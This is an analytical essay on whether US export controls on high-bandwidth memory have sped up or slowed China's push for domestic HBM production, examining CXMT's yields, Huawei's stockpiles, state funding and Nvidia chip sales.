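# Do US memory controls speed up or slow down China's drive for self-sufficiency in high-bandwidth memory?

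## What the controls block and what would count as acceleration

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In December 2024 the US government barred them from selling most HBM to Chinese buyers. The same rule tightened restrictions on the machines Chinese firms would need to make HBM themselves. China had already wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for years. Informed people disagree about whether the rule has sped up or slowed down China's development of HBM, partly because they use "accelerate" to mean different things.

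### How HBM works and who makes it

Nearly every computer and phone uses DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) as its working memory. Ordinary DRAM chips sit apart from the processor and connect to it across the circuit board through fairly narrow channels. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead stacks several DRAM dies (each a single piece of silicon circuitry) on a base die and links them with tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias. The stack sits right next to the processor, which leaves room for many more parallel channels. This design moves far more data per second and uses less power, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026).

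AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply data. Suppose a chip has to read all 100 gigabytes of a language model once for each step of the model's answer. Memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second then allows at most 20 steps a second, however fast the processor calculates. If the processor finishes its calculations sooner, a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars sits idle until more data arrives. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cites an estimate that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

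The three leading producers make 97% of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers. Chinese chip designers also bought from them. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, notes that Huawei used Samsung's HBM2E in its Ascend 910B AI processor.

The generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) run from HBM2 (from 2016) through HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4, with more bandwidth at each step. A designer who can only get an old generation ends up with an inferior AI chip, however good the processor is. China's main contender in HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker.

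A chipmaker can reach a new generation of high-bandwidth memory and still have a low yield, the share of units that meet specification. Small error rates compound as layers are stacked. If each of eight layers comes out right 95% of the time, only about two stacks in three work. *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting by the Russian trade site ServerNews, says that Reuters' sources in October 2026 put the usable share of CXMT's HBM3E chips at just over 20%. At that yield, a factory has to start nearly five units for every one it ships.

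### The product ban and the tool ban

US rules from October 2022 and October 2023 restricted AI processors and advanced chipmaking tools but set no country-wide limit on memory chips, so Chinese firms kept buying HBM in bulk. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, closed that gap with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) (the "December 2024 rule"). It amended and clarified parts of the rule in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule bans both HBM itself and tools for making it.

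The product ban covers HBM sold on its own. The Bureau set the threshold using "memory bandwidth density", which is a stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. Any stack with a density above 2 needs a licence to go to China, and every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit. If the buyer is a Chinese-headquartered company, in China or abroad, officials refuse the licence by default. The ban applies to the two Korean firms through a "foreign direct product rule", under which Washington claims authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology.

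Stacks that score below 3.3 qualify for a narrow exception if the seller is American or allied, the stacks go straight to the site that packages the chip, and the finished chip stays under the separate limits for AI processors. In practice this lets some HBM2 through and stops HBM2E and everything later. (In the rule, 3.3 is only the ceiling of the exception, though CSIS gives it as the threshold of the country-wide ban.) The product ban does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor, so in December 2024 Nvidia could still ship its reduced-performance H20 processor to China with HBM3 inside.

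The tool ban applies to Chinese plants that make advanced DRAM. Under the earlier rules, a plant counted as advanced if its DRAM had a half-pitch, a measure of how fine the circuit pattern is, of 18 nanometres or less. A DRAM maker could stay above that limit and still increase memory density by designing more compact cells or stacking dies, since neither requires a finer pattern. The Bureau replaced the criterion, and a plant now counts as advanced if its DRAM has a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or more than 0.288 gigabits of memory per square millimetre of the package or stack. The density limit covers HBM because stacking eight layers on one footprint multiplies the density by eight.

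The Bureau also began to require licences to export the machines that make through-silicon vias to any destination in China. One category covers machines that etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2% variation. Another covers machines that strip silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the finished vias.

On the same day, the Bureau added 140 organisations to the US Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to any organisation on the list. The additions included XMC, an HBM developer owned by Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, but not CXMT. CSIS called this a big gap because CXMT could still buy many machines used to make both ordinary and advanced memory.

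The product ban and the tool ban may have opposite effects on Chinese HBM. The product ban stops Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling HBM in China, so once a chip designer like Huawei runs out of stock, it has to buy Chinese HBM, smuggle in foreign HBM or do without. This gives CXMT customers it could not have won in open competition, but the tool ban makes it harder for CXMT to supply them.

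The net effect depends on what was holding Chinese makers back. The ban on HBM itself solves their problem if they lacked buyers willing to accept an inferior product, but if they lacked machines and know-how, it only brings them more orders they can't fill. Wang pointed out in *Export Controls and HBM* that the package restricted HBM and the tools for making it at the same time, and CSIS saw little strategic sense in banning the memory while still selling the equipment to produce it.

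The Bureau's separate aim for the product ban was to slow China's production of AI chips while those chips still depended on imported HBM. The ban could achieve that and still speed up China's development of its own memory.

Neither control took full effect immediately. Firms had until 31 December 2024 to comply, and AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese buyers purchased 7 million stacks of Samsung HBM in the final month, on top of 6 million before that. CXMT also stockpiled tools. The 2025 figures therefore cover a period when Chinese designers still had foreign stacks to use and CXMT still had foreign tools to install.

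### The two claims

In CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls' main effect has been to speed up the adoption of Chinese equipment and products, and that they may be achieving what decades of industrial policy could not. Beijing had long pressed Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, they write, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. A firm that may lose its foreign supplier has its own reason to buy at home and to fit its plans to what local suppliers can build. Public money and procurement orders add to that incentive. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell grant that China lost access to frontier chips in the short run, but think the advantage may not last.

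This argument is about chips in general, and much of the evidence comes from older, simpler kinds. A Chinese appliance maker can switch to a local supplier of simple chips because that supplier already exists and its products work. The local HBM supplier was still learning to make the product when the ban began.

The official case for delay came from Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), she described the package as the culmination of an effort to impair China's ability to "indigenize" advanced production. Her statement gives the intent of the controls, and AI Frontiers explains more of how they would cause delay. CXMT relies on machines from a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch companies, and one analysis found that it had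 probably bought enough of them to last through 2026 or 2027. After that, it should have trouble raising output and moving to later generations. On this view, determination can't make up for machines that CXMT can't buy. AI Frontiers also argues that the controls have gaps and should be tightened.

Defenders of the controls can point to signs that they are hurting China. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax the HBM restrictions as part of a trade deal, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Herald. A month later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, named HBM as the bottleneck for Huawei's AI chips. Both are good evidence that the product ban hurt Huawei, but much weaker evidence about whether Chinese HBM is arriving later than it otherwise would have. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell could accept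 both without giving up their argument, because they think a painful shortage drives China's effort to make its own HBM.

Rhodium Group's analysts partly agreed with both views. They wrote in December 2024 that earlier controls had sped up China's campaign for self-reliance, and that the new rule was a gamble on impairing the campaign but would also add even more urgency and resources to it. These claims are compatible because resources can increase while results get worse.

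### Four meanings of "accelerate"

Rhodium's prediction fits *more effort*, meaning more money, engineers, research and attention from top leaders. Of the four meanings, this is probably the easiest to establish and the least informative, because effort is an input. If the controls force CXMT to spend twice as much to develop the same stack, effort has doubled but the stack arrives no sooner.

*An earlier date* is a claim about a particular generation, for instance that China makes HBM3 in 2026 when it would otherwise have done so in 2028. The claim needs a definition of "makes". ChinaTalk's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* cites reports from the second half of 2024 that CXMT was already mass-producing HBM2. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described production of HBM3E in small quantities. Yet in November 2026, *China's memory giants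 have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the 2024 reports used "mass production" loosely. First samples, small batches and volume production can come years apart, and controls could bring one forward while delaying another.

People also express the date as a gap behind the leaders, but changes in that estimate can be hard to interpret. The ChinaTalk analysis put China about four years behind, down from its author's earlier estimate of six to eight. Some of that change may be progress, and some may be better information about where CXMT already was. Zakaria, in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, asks which generation China can reach under the controls. If there is a limit, reaching the generations below it sooner matters less.

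*More domestic output* means more working stacks a year. This measure matters most to a company trying to build AI chips, and it doesn't depend only on how soon a newer generation arrives. CXMT could reach HBM3E early but ship few stacks, or stay at HBM2 and ship many. Counting stacks also gives an HBM2 stack the same weight as an HBM3E stack, although the newer one carries far more data.

*A higher self-sufficiency rate* is the meaning closest to the language of Chinese policy, which set a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip needs from domestic sources by 2025 and reached about 30%. For HBM the rate is domestic output divided by all the HBM that China obtains:

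rate = domestic stacks ÷ (domestic stacks + imported stacks)

Imports appear only in the denominator, so the rate rises when imports fall, even if domestic production does not change. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented case | Domestic stacks | Imported stacks | Total supply | Self-sufficiency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1 million | 9 million | 10 million | 10% |
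| Domestic output doubles, imports collapse | 2 million | 1 million | 3 million | 67% |
| Domestic output flat, imports collapse | 1 million | 1 million | 2 million | 50% |
| Domestic output doubles, imports hold | 2 million | 9 million | 11 million | 18% |

In the second row the rate rises from 10% to 67%, but China has 3 million stacks instead of 10 million and can build less than a third as many AI chips. In the third row the rate reaches 50% even though Chinese makers have not increased their output. In the last row they have doubled their output, as in the second, but the rate has barely changed. A product ban that works will raise this rate almost by definition, so a rising rate alone is not evidence that the ban has helped Chinese manufacturers.

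Real data would be messier. Stacks that Huawei bought in 2024 and used in 2026 count as imports in 2024 and as supply in 2026. Foreign HBM also enters China inside finished Nvidia processors, and a rate based only on loose stacks excludes it.

### Faster than what?

Even the output figure cannot show by itself whether the controls sped China up or slowed it down, because that depends on what output would have been without them, which nobody can observe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese output rises from 1 million stacks to 2 million under the controls. They sped China up if output would otherwise have reached 1.5 million, and slowed it down if output would have reached 4 million.

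The answer also depends on which controls the comparison removes. Without the December 2024 rule, the tool restrictions of 2022 would still be in place. To find out whether banning HBM sales backfired, the right comparison is therefore with a world that has the tool ban but not the sales ban. Judging the whole policy requires a comparison with a world that never had any of the controls, which takes more guesswork.

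Factors other than the controls could account for part of whatever CXMT achieves. The most obvious is the AI boom, which made HBM scarce and lucrative everywhere. A Chinese DRAM maker would have wanted to enter that market under any export policy. Another is Chinese industrial policy, which predates all of the controls. The state's big chip programme dates from 2014 and 2015, and CXMT from 2016, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Critics who attribute all of China's HBM effort to the controls therefore overstate their effect.

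The global memory shortage may have both funded Chinese HBM and delayed it, so its net effect is harder to determine. AI Frontiers reports that DRAM prices rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025 alone, as the leading makers moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM. SemiAnalysis calls the shortage a once-in-four-decades event. High prices raise CXMT's revenue and bring it customers, with or without export controls. Foreign makers might also have had little HBM to sell to China even if Washington had allowed it, in which case the ban reduced China's supply by less than it appears to have. But a firm that can sell every ordinary DRAM chip at a high price has less reason to use its wafers for HBM stacks that mostly fail.

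Chinese memory firms already faced US controls before the December 2024 rule, so some of the delay and determination that people attribute to that rule predates it. The United States put Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese DRAM maker, on the Entity List in 2018, restricted tools for advanced DRAM plants in October 2022, and added YMTC to the Entity List that December. By the time of the 2024 rule, Chinese memory firms had spent years working around restrictions and expecting more.

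CSIS reports that CXMT began buying equipment for HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators had named HBM as a logical next target for controls and ten months before the December 2024 rule. CXMT may have bought the equipment because it expected controls, or because it saw what Nvidia was paying for HBM. A before-and-after comparison that uses December 2024 as the dividing line would count those purchases as part of the pre-control baseline, even if the expected controls prompted them.

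## Assured customers for Chinese memory

Critics who think the product ban speeds China up usually start with the customers it gives Chinese HBM makers. Chinese designers of AI chips have no better option, so they accept early output that would not sell in open competition. The manufacturer's engineers learn to raise the yield by making it in volume, and eventually the product can compete without help. Governments have long used tariffs to shelter their own young industries for the same reason, but in this case a foreign government provides the shelter.

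### Why Chinese firms had neglected HBM

For most of its history, HBM had few buyers. SK Hynix had been developing it since 2013 and for years earned almost nothing from it. Samsung dissolved its HBM team in 2019 because it saw little market. Ray Wang, who recounted this history in December 2024, thinks CXMT skipped HBM for the same reason. He blames China's lag more on underinvestment than on export controls. Meanwhile, CXMT was closing the gap in ordinary DRAM, which showed it could learn to make memory.

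The home market was also tiny. Wang cites an estimate that Chinese AI chips used 1% of the world's HBM in 2024, most of it from Samsung. He also reports that China provided 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue that year. Both figures can be right only if Chinese firms were buying far more HBM than they used, and they were stockpiling it. A Chinese newcomer would have had to win these few customers from Samsung with an older product.

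Guaranteed buyers would solve that problem. Wang predicted that the December 2024 rule would help push Chinese designers towards Chinese-made HBM and attract more public and private investment. He also expected the tool restrictions to slow CXMT.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue more broadly for CSIS that the controls aligned Chinese buyers with Chinese suppliers, which decades of state pressure had failed to do. They cite a forecast by market research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. They also count at least nine Chinese AI chipmakers with more than 10,000 units shipped or on order. Most of those firms are potential customers for CXMT.

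Huawei's latest chips may be an example of such coordination. Huawei says its Ascend 950 series uses two proprietary kinds of HBM, but it has not said who makes them. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM outside the industry standard, which would let them make up for the lower bandwidth of CXMT's memory. If Huawei could order freely from SK Hynix, it would have little reason to build a processor around one struggling supplier.

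### Selling stacks at a 25% yield

In October 2026 CXMT was preparing to start making HBM3E at a yield of 20% to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). CXMT had already sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. The sources said it was going ahead because those designers could not get enough advanced memory to raise their own output.

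The designers' alternative was the grey market. Chinese chipmakers have relied on it more and more since the ban, and HBM there typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026).

A low yield raises the cost of every unit that works, because the good units have to pay for the bad ones:

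cost per usable unit = cost of processing one unit ÷ yield

If both companies spend $100 on each unit they start, SK Hynix spends $143 per usable unit at a 70% yield, while CXMT spends $400 at a 25% yield, or 2.8 times as much. Across CXMT's reported yield range of 20% to 30%, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 2.3. Assuming equal processing costs probably understates CXMT's disadvantage. Wang and colleagues put its cost per bit for DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, more than 30% above that of the three leaders.

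In a normal market, only buyers with nowhere else to go would cover that cost. SK Hynix's gross margin in 2025 was about 60%, so on average it sold products for around 2.5 times what they cost to make. If HBM earned the same margin, the $143 unit would sell for about $360, and CXMT would lose money by matching that price. But if "several times" the foreign price means three times, a smuggled unit costs a Chinese designer more than $1,000, and CXMT could charge double its own cost and still undercut the smuggler. These numbers are rough, but one of Reuters' sources also expects CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products.

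Whether sales then raise the yield depends partly on where the losses occur. For eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume that 35% of CXMT's DRAM dies are good enough and that 70% of units survive stacking and packaging, which gives an overall yield of about 25%.

If CXMT raised its die yield to 85%, the low end of the normal range for mature DRAM of this generation, its overall yield would reach 60% with no improvement in stacking. Perfect stacking with today's dies would raise it to only 35%. Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle, which seems to conflict with their own figures, though they expect stacking to get harder as CXMT moves from eight layers to twelve.

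CXMT gets some of the practice it needs in making dies from its huge output of ordinary DRAM, which does not depend on HBM customers. But HBM dies are larger and more demanding, and CXMT can get better at stacking them only by doing it. Wang and colleagues also suspect that CXMT's equipment limits its die yield, a limit that more orders cannot remove.

Reuters reported that CXMT had sent customers two versions of its HBM3E, one with changes meant to improve yields. This is an early sign of learning, but volume sales had not begun, so it was too early to know whether the changes would raise yields.

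### Other ways to get memory

Chinese chip designers have depended less on domestic memory than this argument implies, mainly because they stockpiled foreign memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China accumulated 13 million foreign HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before production losses.

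The research group Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile would run out in 2026, after Huawei had made another 280,000 Ascend 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, and that one package in five fails. On those assumptions, Huawei's production from late 2024 to the end of 2025 used about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million for 2026.

For at least the first year of the ban, Huawei faced the prospect of a shortage more than an actual one. That gave it some reason to start work early with a new supplier, since designing a processor around that supplier's memory takes time. But Huawei had little reason to pay a premium for CXMT's early stacks while it still had Samsung's in storage.

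The stockpile also suits only some chips. It consists largely of 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks, and Huawei's new Ascend 950DT needs faster, larger ones. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show where Huawei finds memory for each chip:

| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, no HBM | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
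| Chinese HBM (CXMT and XMC) | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

By this estimate, only 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese HBM. The smuggling figures are the weakest, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative.

Half of the chips probably don't use HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the low-power DRAM used in phones, partly because the memory modules in a purported photograph sit too far from the processor. The chip has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. Huawei intends it for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's prompt, which needs less bandwidth than generating the answer. CXMT may well supply this memory. If so, the ban has brought it orders for memory close to what it already makes well, and it learns little about HBM from filling them.

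Smuggling takes more customers away from CXMT. Wang and colleagues describe intermediaries in third countries that ship partly assembled modules into China, where someone removes the HBM and repackages it with a Chinese processor. The researchers believe that Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 if they could get it through any channel. That supports the critics' claim that the ban keeps these customers with CXMT, but it also means the customers will leave whenever they find another source.

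CXMT seems to have enough buyers for the HBM it can make. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and expects Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba to compete for a growing share. Once a manufacturer can sell everything it makes, another customer can push up the price without directly adding to output.

### What the AI boom would have done anyway

CXMT's original reason for ignoring HBM disappeared before the ban. Wang cites a projection that the world HBM market would grow from $4 billion in 2023 to as much as $33 billion in 2027. By the time of the ban, SK Hynix and Micron had already sold all the HBM they would produce until late 2025. Reuters' sources say CXMT began developing HBM3E internally as early as 2024.

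Without the ban, CXMT would have had to compete with Samsung for Chinese customers. Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold so much HBM to China because it had failed to get its memory into Western AI chips. Samsung would presumably have kept selling HBM to China in 2025, and CXMT's early product would have struggled to compete.

By 2026 Samsung needed Chinese buyers less. It took a third of world HBM revenue in the second quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures quoted by Reuters. Micron expects memory supply to stay tight beyond 2027, according to *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a Chinese news report from 观察者网. Even without the ban, some Chinese designers would probably have run short of memory and turned to CXMT. The ban may therefore have had the most potential to help CXMT in 2025, but the stockpile absorbed much of the effect that year. In 2026, when the stockpile was running out, the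 world shortage would have sent CXMT some of the same customers anyway.

Chinese buyers pay several times what others pay for HBM, mostly because of the ban, since smugglers charge for their trouble and risk. The world shortage cannot explain the gap because it raises prices everywhere.

The prices of finished AI chips are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Reuters' sources said that Huawei had raised its quoted price for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). They also said that Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and that two smaller firms, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, had made similar increases. 观察者网 reported that Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper it had published no news of a price rise.

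The world shortage had worsened, and Huawei's stockpile was running down as a delayed effect of the ban. The ban itself was already 21 months old and had not suddenly become stricter that summer. General demand for AI chips probably contributed too, since the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, rose by a third, from about 60,000 yuan in January to more than 80,000. The price of the older 910C, which does contain HBM, rose by about a fifth.

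The shortage also weakens the claim that only captive buyers would pay enough to cover the cost of CXMT's low yields. SK Hynix's operating margin reached 73% in the first quarter of 2026. If HBM earned the same margin, the unit that cost $143 to make in the earlier example would sell for more than $500, and CXMT could cover its $400 cost even at the world price. HBM probably earns less, because ordinary DRAM is now more profitable. Still, in a shortage this severe, CXMT might have found buyers for its poor early output without any ban.

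### Ordinary DRAM competes for the same wafers

The memory shortage has also made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable. Memory costs have risen five- to sevenfold since early 2025, according to China Daily's *Phone prices jump amid AI chip supply squeeze* (2026). Wang and colleagues report that ordinary DRAM earns CXMT a much higher margin than HBM and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. HBM would therefore have to sell for more than three times as much per bit just to bring in the same revenue per wafer.

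CXMT has mostly stayed with ordinary DRAM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM, less than 2%. Its prospectus for a stock market listing in 2026 does not mention HBM.

CXMT also has assured customers for ordinary DRAM. *China memory makers fuel local chip equipment push* (Sherri Wang, 2026) cites a Reuters report that CXMT signed a long-term supply agreement with Tencent worth more than 20 billion yuan (about $2.9 billion). Alibaba's cloud business is a major customer and owns nearly 4% of CXMT. The product ban does not cover ordinary DRAM, so Tencent and Alibaba could have bought it from Samsung if Samsung had enough to sell. CXMT got this business without the ban, and the business gives it a reason to put off HBM.

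Wang and colleagues do expect a shift, to nearly 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026. But they think ordinary DRAM is the better business for now, so their forecast partly assumes that the government will press CXMT to make HBM. If they are right, high bids from Chinese chip designers are not enough to make CXMT shift wafers to HBM. A defender of the acceleration argument could answer that Beijing is applying this pressure only because the ban created a shortage. That is plausible, but then the ban works mainly through the state, and the size of its effect depends on what Beijing would have demanded without it.

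### Would selling Nvidia chips weaken the drive?

If Chinese memory makers benefit from having captive customers, the United States could reduce that benefit by selling China finished AI chips. A company that buys an Nvidia processor has less need for a Huawei chip, and Huawei then needs less memory from CXMT.

According to AI Frontiers, the US decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 partly on the theory that Chinese companies with access to American chips won't want inferior Chinese ones. The HBM ban supports this strategy by limiting how many good chips Huawei can make.

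Patel and colleagues disagreed in September 2025, after Washington had banned Nvidia's weaker H20 chip and then signalled that it would license it. They argued that China's pursuit of self-sufficiency predates the controls and that chip sales would not slow it. They said sales would only give China a buffer while its own production caught up.

Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China should have provided a test. President Trump said in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications case by case. It approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite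 approvals*).

Beijing was holding back imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. According to CSIS, the Chinese government had been encouraging firms to avoid American chips unless absolutely necessary. In August it let the first H200 deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent under individual import licences. Each company's US-approved allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November, although Chinese technology firms wanted them.

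On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the following quarter. So at the start of December 2026 American policy allowed H200 sales in principle, but Nvidia had no plans to ship more.

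Too few chips have reached the mainland to show whether large sales would weaken demand for Chinese memory. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each by November. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are two and a half times the number of Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM in 2026, and each is much more powerful. If Beijing released them all at once, prices for Huawei's chips would probably fall, and so would the price Huawei could pay for CXMT's stacks. How much that would slow CXMT depends on whether it makes HBM for profit or because the government wants it to. The way CXMT has divided its wafers suggests that government pressure matters more, which favours Patel and colleagues' view.

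Beijing's import limits are more informative. Chinese officials seem to share the American premise that Nvidia chips would draw customers away from domestic ones, and they are willing to leave Chinese companies short of computing power to prevent it. This complicates the case against the US ban, because if Beijing can create captive customers by refusing imports, it does not need the ban to do so. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell could reply that decades of Chinese pressure achieved little before the controls, and that Beijing can do without H200s now only because the controls helped to build up Huawei and its rivals. The H200 episode does not settle which side is right.

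Patel and colleagues also expected Beijing to stop discouraging Nvidia purchases as soon as Huawei ran out of HBM, unless the policy was a bluff to get a better chip. Huawei's stockpile was nearly gone by November 2026, according to Epoch AI's estimate, but Beijing had let in only a small number of Nvidia chips. The policy has so far lasted further into the shortage than they expected.

### Why Beijing asked for HBM

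In the 2025 trade talks, China asked for relief from the HBM controls, which seems to weaken the argument that they speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. If Beijing thought the ban was helping its memory industry, it probably wouldn't use bargaining power to end it. Patel and colleagues took the request as confirmation that memory was the bottleneck, because Beijing asked for HBM and not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced processors.

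But the ban could have hurt China overall, by keeping Huawei from building some AI chips, while still helping CXMT. The request might also have been a negotiating position.

Beijing asked for foreign HBM but turned away H200s that contain it, probably because the two imports affect Huawei differently. HBM stacks sold separately let Huawei build and sell more processors, while finished Nvidia chips take its customers. CXMT would have lost some buyers to foreign stacks, and Beijing was apparently prepared to accept that to support Chinese processors. If Washington had agreed, CXMT would have faced Samsung again in its home market, unless Beijing later restricted HBM imports as it has restricted the H200.

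## State and private money for memory makers

A plant for up-to-date DRAM typically costs more than $10 billion, according to China Money Network's *CXMT Plans Second Memory-Chip Plant in Beijing Amid Expansion Drive* (2026), and its owner may wait years for a profit. CXMT started production in 2019 and lost money until 2025. The controls could therefore speed up China's drive by bringing in money as well as customers, because officials and investors who fear losing foreign memory might cover a Chinese maker's losses when they otherwise would not. Rhodium Group expected the December 2024 rule to add resources to China's campaign in this way.

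The controls speed up China's HBM drive through funding only if they bring in money that would not have come otherwise and some of that money goes to HBM. Very little of the money behind CXMT clearly meets both conditions.

### How the Big Fund works

The central government invests in chips mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It buys shares in chip companies rather than giving grants, so it gains or loses with them. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in May 2024. The Ministry of Finance has the largest stake in this third phase, alongside state-owned banks and local governments' investment firms, as Lim reported in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (2024).

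The Big Fund has taken minority stakes in the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Its second phase held 8.73% of CXMT before the company's 2026 listing. Its first phase holds 11.97% of YMTC and its second holds 11.38%, according to TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Wei Jun, a vice-president of all three phases, was also a director of both companies, according to CXMT's draft prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025).

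Local governments invest alongside the Big Fund and sometimes put in more than it does. In 2023 Changxin Xinqiao, a CXMT affiliate, raised 39 billion yuan for a DRAM plant. The Big Fund's second phase supplied 14.56 billion yuan, and two investors linked to the city of Hefei supplied the rest, according to Shilov's *China Increases Investment in Domestic Memory Maker to $5.4 Billion*.

The first phase of China's national chip fund drew more than 500 billion yuan from local funds and private equity into the chip industry as a whole, and the second drew nearly 600 billion, according to 环球网's *官宣!国家大基金三期成立* (2024), a Chinese news report. These totals probably include money that cities would have spent on chips anyway.

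Hefei, where CXMT has its headquarters, published a chip industry plan in 2013, before the Big Fund existed. In 2016 the city's investment company put up 14.4 billion of the first 18 billion yuan for the CXMT project, a sum equal to about 23% of Hefei's general budget revenue that year. According to Li Ziyan's *从长鑫科技看地方国资硬科技产业培育*, a study for the Chinese credit-rating agency Dagong, a city-owned firm paid for buildings and production lines, while a team under the founder, Zhu Yiming, ran the business. City investors later became limited partners in CXMT's largest shareholder, a partnership that one of Zhu's companies manages. The city investors carry much of the financial risk but leave the technical decisions to Zhu.

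Hefei also helped CXMT borrow. In 2019, two city-owned firms guaranteed bank loans that run until 2031, according to the prospectus. The banks have less reason to worry about CXMT's losses because they can collect from those firms if CXMT defaults.

### Did the third phase focus on memory?

When the third phase of China's Big Fund launched in May 2024, several news outlets reported that it would favour HBM. Chan wrote in *China Big Fund kicks off 3rd phase capital support* that it was likely to prioritise AI computing power, HBM and lithography. If so, Beijing was setting aside money for HBM half a year before the United States banned its sale to China.

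Reports that China's third Big Fund would prioritise HBM seem to go back to one broker's forecast. *China's Third Big Fund to Have Wider Investment Scope, Insiders Say* (Li and Fan, 2024) quoted an unnamed industry insider who expected the fund to keep supporting equipment and materials and also to prioritise expensive kinds of DRAM such as HBM. 环球网 attributed the same prediction, in nearly the same words, to Huaxin Securities, a Chinese brokerage. Asia Business Daily's *China Establishes 'Largest Ever' Semiconductor Fund... Countering US Pressure* also names Huaxin as the source. The fund itself had announced no such priority.

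The forecast also rested on a doubtful belief, shared by the insider and Huaxin, that the first two phases had concentrated on equipment and materials. The first phase put 60% to 70% of its money into chip manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce's *China’s “Big Fund III” Invested RMB 450 Million in Semiconductor Equipment* (2025).

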